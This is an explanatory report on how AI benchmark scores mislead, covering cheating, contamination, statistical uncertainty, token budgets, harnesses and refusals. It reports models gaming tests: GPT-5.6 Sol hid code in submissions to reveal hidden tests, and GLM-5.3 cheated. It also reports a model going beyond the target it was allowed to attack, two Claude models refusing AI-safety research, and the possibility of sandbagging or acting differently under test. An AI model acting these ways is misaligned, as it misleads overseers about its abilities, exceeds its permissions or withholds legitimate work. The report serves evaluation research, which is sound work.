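In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

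METR normally makes six attempts per task. Suppose the model solves the task honestly in two attempts, fails honestly in one and cheats in three. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate on this task is 2/6, or 33%. If they discard the cheating attempts, it is 2/3, or 67%. If they count cheating as success, it is 5/6, or 83%. The effect on the time horizon is much larger, because a few long tasks determine where the curve falls to 50%.

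| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

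METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can hide ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success exaggerates ability, because finding a leaked answer may be much easier than doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts inflates the success rate if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because those attempts would otherwise have failed.

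For most purposes, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three, since cheating doesn't produce the work the task requires. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6's result. METR also concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

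Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. Any cheating they miss still counts as success. The amount of cheating can also vary with the wording of the instructions.

Models can also take shortcuts without hacking, by finding existing solutions. In its first study of code review, METR excluded several attempts in which the model had found the original human solution on the internet. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

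### Contamination

A model may also have seen the tasks or their solutions in its training data, which is called contamination. This exaggerates its ability, much as giving students the exam questions in advance would exaggerate theirs, even if they didn't memorise every answer. Benchmarks made from public software projects are especially prone to this because AI developers train models on the same projects.

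OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required the "edit_only" setting, which the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this setting had been added in a particular later version of the software. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over half a year.

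To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, tests and original solution, and had 15 turns to extract what the other models had memorized. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained. When the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not included the answer. All three models could reproduce either the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

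Such a test can prove that a model has seen a task but can't rule it out, because a model may fail to recite a solution and still find the task easier for having seen it. The test also doesn't measure how many points contamination added to a score, although OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen. The same test revealed less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete solution.

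Evaluators can also try to prevent contamination. Some add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to find the benchmark's files and remove them from training data, but this works only if developers do so. Keeping the tasks private is safer. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to more of them.

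## What the average hides and how uncertain it is

Two very different models can both have a 73% success rate, even if every attempt is scored correctly. One might solve the same 73% of tasks every time and never solve the rest, while the other has a 73% chance of solving each task. Evaluators can tell them apart by having each model attempt the same tasks repeatedly. They summarise the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks.

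Extra attempts make no difference to the steady model, so it scores 73% on both measures whatever k is. The erratic model's scores for five attempts are:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.27⁵ = 99.9%

pass^5 = 0.73⁵ = 21%

These two models are the extremes. If attempts at a task are independent, any model with a 73% success rate has a pass@5 between 73% and 99.9% and a pass^5 between 21% and 73%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the lower limit for pass^k from the fact that the average of the kth powers of several probabilities is never less than the kth power of their average. AISI's April page gives only the success rate, which isn't enough to show where in these ranges a model falls.

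### How consistent real models are

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three freely downloadable models on SWE-bench Verified ten times each in several configurations, for 60,000 attempts in all. The table shows two of their results beside those of the two imaginary models.

| Model | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (imaginary) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
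| Erratic (imaginary) | 73% | 99.9% | 21% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

If Devstral-2 had the same chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would be 99% and its pass^5 would be 10%. Its actual scores are much closer to the steady model's. Still, the gap between its pass@5 and pass^5 means that five attempts would produce both successes and failures on about 27% of the tasks.

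Other models vary more. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 attempted 32 programming test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had picked a model they expected to be unreliable. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none.

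Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five attempts per task. They scored consistency as the average of (2q − 1)² over the tasks, where q is the share of attempts that succeeded. The steady model would score 1 and the erratic model 0.21. Consistency was low for all 15 models and improved little over the two years, despite large gains in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

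A model's results can still vary between runs at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from its choice of words, because of small numerical differences in how the computers process each request. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, which led to different first commands. One run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

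### Retrying a task and relying on the result

*τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced pass^k, describes pass@k as suited to programming tasks with good automated tests, because the tests identify the attempt that worked, and pass^k as suited to customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer.

An attacker looking for a way into a computer system can also retry and check. On a task where a model succeeds one time in ten, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, so a low success rate can still be worrying. But pass@k exaggerates a model's usefulness to anyone who can't tell which attempt succeeded or for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences.

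A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to handle every refund correctly. If the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

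The two measures also help explain why a success rate has risen. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The success rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. The overall difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Even in banking support, where the average rose most, the success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

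### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every success rate, to show how much it might differ on other tasks of the same kind. For a success rate p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. If evaluators calculate it correctly for many benchmarks, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true success rate. For a measured success rate of 73%, the margin is 19 percentage points either way with 20 tasks, 9 points with 100 and 4 points with 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

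Making more attempts at the same tasks takes much less work than writing new ones, but it shrinks the margin only if the model's results vary between attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating these as 100 separate tasks gives a margin of 9 points. That is correct for the erratic model, because each attempt has a fresh 73% chance of success whichever task it belongs to. The steady model gets the same result on all five attempts at a task, so the evaluators still have only 20 independent results and the margin is still 19 points.

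Real models need a formula that covers the cases in between. With r attempts at each of n tasks:

standard error = √((B + W/r)/n)

B measures how much the model's true chance of success varies between tasks, and W measures how much results vary, on average, between attempts at the same task. Both are variances, and they add up to p(1 − p), so the formula reduces to the simpler one when r = 1. More attempts per task reduce only the W part, while more tasks reduce both. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. Four attempts per task halve the variance compared with one attempt, but even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds. Tripling the number of tasks, with one attempt at each, would also cut it by two thirds.

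Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the mistake with simulated results for 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times, with a success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but the correct margin was 14. AISI's method avoids the mistake because it starts from the success rate on each task.

Tasks can also be related. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Accounting for this tripled the standard error. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar problem, since its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects.

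### When there are only ten attempts

The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable for small samples. If a model succeeds on 12 of 12 attempts, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model could still fail on another attempt. AISI's July subset has eight expert-level tasks. With that many tasks, the margin around 73% is 31 points, which puts the top of the interval at an impossible 104%.

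An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For 12 successes out of 12, it starts at about 74%, because a model with that true rate has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and a model with a lower rate has a smaller chance.

| Successes | Usual formula | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
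| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on thousands of simulated benchmarks with known success rates. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual formula for large samples. The 95% intervals from that formula contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples. They consider exact intervals a little too wide. The choice among these hardly matters for a reader, since with ten attempts any of them leaves a range about 50 percentage points wide or more.

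Counts this small are common in tests on cyber ranges, where each attempt is a whole simulated attack. If all ten attempts use the same range, the interval applies only to the model's chance of success on that range, not on other networks.

### When one model beats another

Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. The second rate is twice the first, but the exact confidence intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, which starts by treating all true rates as equally likely, still gives a 90% probability that the second model is better, but there is very little support for saying that it is twice as good.

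Two models can differ in ability even if their confidence intervals overlap. For example, the intervals overlap for a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts and one that succeeds in 12 of 12. But if the models were equally good, four failures among the 22 attempts would all come from the first model only 3% of the time.

On larger benchmarks, comparing the models task by task can reduce the uncertainty. If two models score 73% and 80% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the margin of error on the seven-point difference is about 12 points. If they attempted the same 100 tasks and tended to fail the same ones, some of the chance variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the margin falls to about 8 points. That is still too wide to establish a lead, but the reduction is why Miller asks evaluators to publish the paired difference as well as the two scores. Readers who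 have only the two percentages can't calculate the smaller margin.

Repeated runs help show which model does better on one benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs, depending on the configuration. They estimate that, with typical variation, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. A two-point lead based on one run of each model is therefore weak evidence of progress. Even a lead confirmed by 36 runs could disappear on a different set of tasks. For Devstral-2, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, while the standard error that also allows for the choice of tasks was about 2.2.

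### How often evaluations report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover the reports that AI companies publish with new models, and practice may have improved since 2024. Outside language model research, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that over half of the papers at a 2023 medical imaging conference gave no estimate of uncertainty.

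*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires a measure of uncertainty with every summary score. For full credit, evaluators must also state the number of runs. Readers need both because evaluators can get a misleadingly narrow interval by counting repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks.

### Tasks are not a random draw

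Every interval for a model's performance beyond the benchmark itself depends on an assumption about where the tasks came from. Miller treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imagined, infinite "super-population" of questions, and the interval estimates the model's success rate on that whole population. Pollsters can try to sample a real population at random, but nobody has a list of all expert-level hacking tasks from which to draw a benchmark.

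Benchmark makers mostly choose tasks by hand or use what is available. Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17% used random sampling for at least some of their tasks, and 7% used only random sampling. About 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning they used whatever data was easy to get.

The resulting bias can raise or lower a model's score. Bean and colleagues mention mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would overstate how well it handles similar problems with larger numbers. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, because its organisers removed questions that models could answer.

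Milletarì and Kundu call random selection "a modeling assumption" and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In one of their examples, three quarters of the tasks in a population are hard for an agent, which succeeds on them 20% of the time, and one quarter are easy, with 80% success. The agent's true success rate is therefore 35%. If a benchmark maker who wants a balanced test writes 500 tasks of each kind, the agent will score about 50%, with a calculated margin of error of 3 points. Another thousand tasks chosen in the same way would narrow the margin to about 2 points, but the score would stay around 50%.

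## How much effort went into getting the model to succeed

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Two teams that differ in elicitation can publish very different success rates for the same model on the same tasks, even if both score every attempt correctly. The margin of error on a success rate doesn't show how the model would do with more help from evaluators.

The prompt, meaning the written instructions, is the easiest thing to change. It might only tell a model to find the flag, or it might also list the installed tools and advise the model to try another approach when it gets stuck. Tools matter because a model that can run code can use it to check its calculations. The scaffold determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it. Evaluators also choose how many tokens a model may use, how many answers it may submit and whether it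 is told when an answer is wrong. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text they produce to work through a problem before they act.

Some evaluators go further and alter the model. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, can make a model better at one type of task or less likely to refuse it. A developer can also switch off safeguards, such as separate software that blocks dangerous requests, so the test measures what the model could do without them.

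Published scores often omit these details. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources of benchmark results, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget, 34 omitted the number of independent attempts at each task, and 28 omitted the number of answers a model could submit per attempt.

### What larger token budgets add

To find out how much such choices matter, McFadyen and colleagues ran three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in the same scaffold. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and the hard part of HealthBench, in which a language model grades medical answers against doctors' rubrics. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right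 and five without. The study also uses earlier AISI data from ten models on capture-the-flag tasks and five on a cyber range (a simulated network), with five attempts per task, all with feedback. In total, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks.

In the main experiment, the researchers raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, let the scaffold summarise older work, and allowed up to 999 submissions. To save tokens, the software ended an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

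The table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The baseline for the gain from a larger budget is the budget that other evaluators typically allow, or the highest of their budgets where they vary. The gain from resubmission is the difference between a model's first answer and its best answer in the same attempt. The two gains can't be added because they overlap: extra submissions use extra tokens.

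| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmission, no feedback | Gain from resubmission, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
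| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Larger token budgets added about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam and almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. SWE-Bench Pro probably gained little because its typical budget was already generous. That can't explain the HealthBench result, because the budget there grew more than 600-fold. A model answering a medical question without tools may have little use for extra tokens, whereas a model working on a mathematics problem can use them to run code and test its ideas.

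Models differed widely around the two 12-point averages, with a reported spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the researchers had only the 12 public problems, so each one counted for more than eight points, and newer models may have seen them in training. On those problems, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. A test that stops at 1 million tokens would therefore understate the gap between older and newer models.

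AISI's summary of this research says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This exceeds the small gains on software tasks mainly because it starts from a lower budget. One million tokens is near the low end of what other evaluators allow on these benchmarks, while McFadyen and colleagues measured from the high end, and most of the improvement happens between the two.

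The 25% is probably also a relative increase, such as from 52% to 65%, rather than 25 percentage points. AISI reports a similar increase of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but the average gain on that benchmark in the paper was only 12 points, even when measured from 64,000 tokens.

### Trying again after a wrong answer

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, including the two where larger budgets made almost no difference, and it helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Judging from the gains McFadyen and colleagues report, the models' first answers there were right about 24% of the time. Trying again without feedback raised this to about 33%, and trying again with feedback raised it to about 50%.

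Some of the gain with feedback could come from ruling out wrong answers one by one. A model that has narrowed a question down to five equally likely answers has a 20% chance of success with one submission but is certain to succeed with five, even though it has no more expertise in the subject. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions for this reason, but some short-answer questions also have only a few plausible answers. Getting 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro.

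The scoring was generous even without feedback. An attempt counted as a success if any submission in it was right, although the model got no indication of which one was. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

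Whether such feedback exists outside a test depends on the work. A hacker can usually see whether an attack got in, and software can check a formal proof. But someone who asks a model a chemistry question because they don't know the answer can't tell the model when it's wrong. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider the feedback least realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. Programming falls in between. Programmers can run code and see it fail, but the tests in SWE-Bench Pro were written for a known solution, and nobody has such tests for a feature that doesn't exist yet.

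Evaluators can also use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that split the same token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Splitting the budget helps when a model can finish quickly but often makes mistakes, and hurts when the task takes a lot of work before the model can reach an answer.

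### Longer attempts at hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI published early evidence about token budgets from work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Until late 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed results by much, because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI found that newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

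The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be a little over five points per doubling, so each further five points would take about twice as many tokens as the previous five.

A small token budget lowers success rates most on long tasks. For 78 capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. Each tenfold increase in human time raised the number of tokens needed roughly five to ten times, though individual tasks varied a lot. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

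The effort put into getting a model to succeed has a large effect on its time horizon. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The increase is probably real, but the 14-hour figure is a rough estimate because it seems to exceed the length of any task the models attempted. When AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took an expert 12 hours.

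The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every four months with the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months with the larger one. A small fixed budget therefore understates a newer model's ability more than an older one's. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

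### The same model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the scaffold can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need. This isn't a success rate, but it depends on elicitation in the same way.

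ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two harnesses and published both results on the day the model was released. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model remembers only the notes it decides to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations.

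| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores used different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses use the maximum setting. With the better harness, the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. On the games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, so a larger token budget isn't always the way to raise a low score.

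OpenAI had explained the cause several weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

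OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests itself. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models and says that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter is better for predicting what OpenAI's customers will get. Equal conditions can still put a model at a disadvantage if it learned in training to rely on keeping its reasoning.

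Scores from different harnesses can't be compared. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so the coverage exaggerated a real advance.

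### What a success costs

The same percentage can be cheap or expensive to achieve. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators also report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Dividing both by the number of attempts gives an equivalent formula:

expected cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate

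If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, someone who keeps trying will spend $100 on average before succeeding. Irregular gives two examples from its own hacking tests:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and using a known weakness | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

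The model had a higher success rate on the network task, but a success there cost $965, compared with $224 on the other task. Many criminals could afford either amount, even though both success rates look negligible. Irregular argues that a task should count as practically solved if success is affordable, even when it is rare.

Evaluators can also use the cost per success to choose a token budget. When the budget is too small, hardly any attempts succeed and the cost per success is very high. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. In the network task, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average and all attempts averaged $40.18, which suggests that much of the money went to attempts with little chance of succeeding. If every success came within the first $10, stopping each attempt there would reduce the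 expected cost per success to $240 or less.

The expected cost is an average. At a success rate of 1.7%, it covers about 59 attempts, but 59 independent attempts would still have a 36% chance of producing no successes. A 95% chance of at least one success would require about 175 attempts, or roughly $670.

When successes are rare, the estimate is also very uncertain. A rate of 4.16% could mean one success in 24 attempts. In that case, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000. With no successes, the expected cost can't be calculated this way, so evaluators should say how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after $2.

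Irregular intends the measure for attackers who can retry freely or choose among many targets. It means less where a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the way in. Prices also change, and an attacker may have a better or worse scaffold than the evaluators. Irregular therefore suggests reporting token counts alongside the dollar figures.

### Refusals, deliberate failure and awareness of tests

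A model can fail a task by refusing to do it. Suppose a model refuses on 20% of its attempts and succeeds on 73% of the others. Its success rate is 58% if the evaluators count refusals as failures and 73% if they leave them out. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, while the higher one is closer to what someone who could get around the refusals would achieve, provided the refused tasks were no harder than the rest.

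Refusals can make a test of dangerous abilities impossible to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI could not complete its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, refused nothing. Comparing their scores would have reflected willingness to comply as well as skill. Irregular later tested the next version, GLM-5.3, on 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it also refused nothing and completed three of the attacks at least once. Refusals therefore can't explain why it never completed the other ten.

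Developers can avoid the problem by giving evaluators a version without safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3, another downloadable model, on 41 tasks from a benchmark called ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable proprietary models did this 20 times on average with their safeguards off. Customers using those models with safeguards on might have much less success.

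Reports don't always make the test conditions clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares how often two models went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence giving these results doesn't specify whether Astra's safeguards were also off.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would look like an ordinary failure, and extra tokens would not help. Evaluators can look for signs in the model's reasoning, or check whether it fails tasks much easier than others it can do, but they can easily mistake confusion for intent. Intelligibberish's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), a second-hand account of AISI tests on AI research tasks, describes an automated grader that flagged some responses as possible sabotage, but human reviewers concluded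 that the models had misunderstood the tasks. Outright refusal was a more visible problem in those tests, as two Claude models frequently refused research related to AI safety.

A model's score can be too high or too low if the model suspects it is being tested. A simulated company with an implausible name and a file called "flag" may look like an exercise. The model might then help with an attack it would refuse to carry out against a real company, which would raise its score above what an attacker would get. It might also follow the rules more carefully than usual, or hold back. You can't tell from the success rate alone whether any of this happened, and more attempts under the same conditions wouldn't correct for it.

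### When a score is a lower bound

If a model is still improving when the evaluators stop, its score is a lower bound on what it could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues look at how much a model gained in the last doubling of its budget, and convert this to a rate per tenfold increase:

rate of improvement = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

They treat the curve as flat if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 70% with 25 million tokens and 73% with 50 million is improving by about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its curve is not flat.

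By this standard, all ten models were still improving on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI used the same limit when it measured Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, so the model would probably have scored higher with a larger budget. AISI has since reported higher scores for the latest models with more than 100 million tokens.

A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help in that scaffold, not that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative estimate of what extra computing can achieve. Testers can also tune some models more than others in the same comparison. AISI warns that its tests may slightly understate what downloadable models can do because it had not tuned them for the tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now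 match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A score is not always a lower bound on a model's performance in practice. It could already be higher than that performance if the model found leaked answers, passed lenient tests or used feedback that real work doesn't provide, even though better elicitation might raise the score further.

Evaluators may also put in far more effort than ordinary users would. Few people would let a model submit hundreds of answers or pay for ten attempts at every question, and some users can't reproduce the test at all. After Astra's release, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, and The Next Web reports that the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers cannot buy. In the same article, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running evaluations under different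 conditions until the number improves. A company that tries ten set-ups and publishes the best result will also benefit from luck.

Cost is a fairly weak objection, at least for hacking tasks. Even AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, which most people who would want to try could afford. Ordinary users can also have a better set-up than the evaluators. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex keep a model's reasoning and summarise long conversations by default, which the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 does not.

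The right amount of effort depends on what the score is for. An office worker choosing an assistant needs to know how often it succeeds on the first try with normal settings. A government worried about a well-funded attacker needs results from large budgets, many attempts and a model without safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing success rates over a range of budgets, to show what people with few resources could do as well as what a well-resourced group might achieve.

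## What the human experts were asked to do

People's scores depend on time, tools and effort, just as models' scores do. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a benchmark's tasks, and a claim that a model is "better than experts" compares its success rate with such a baseline. The claim means little until the reader knows who the experts were, how many took part, what they were paid, how much time they had, what tools they could use and whether they had practised.

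### GPQA and its four expert scores

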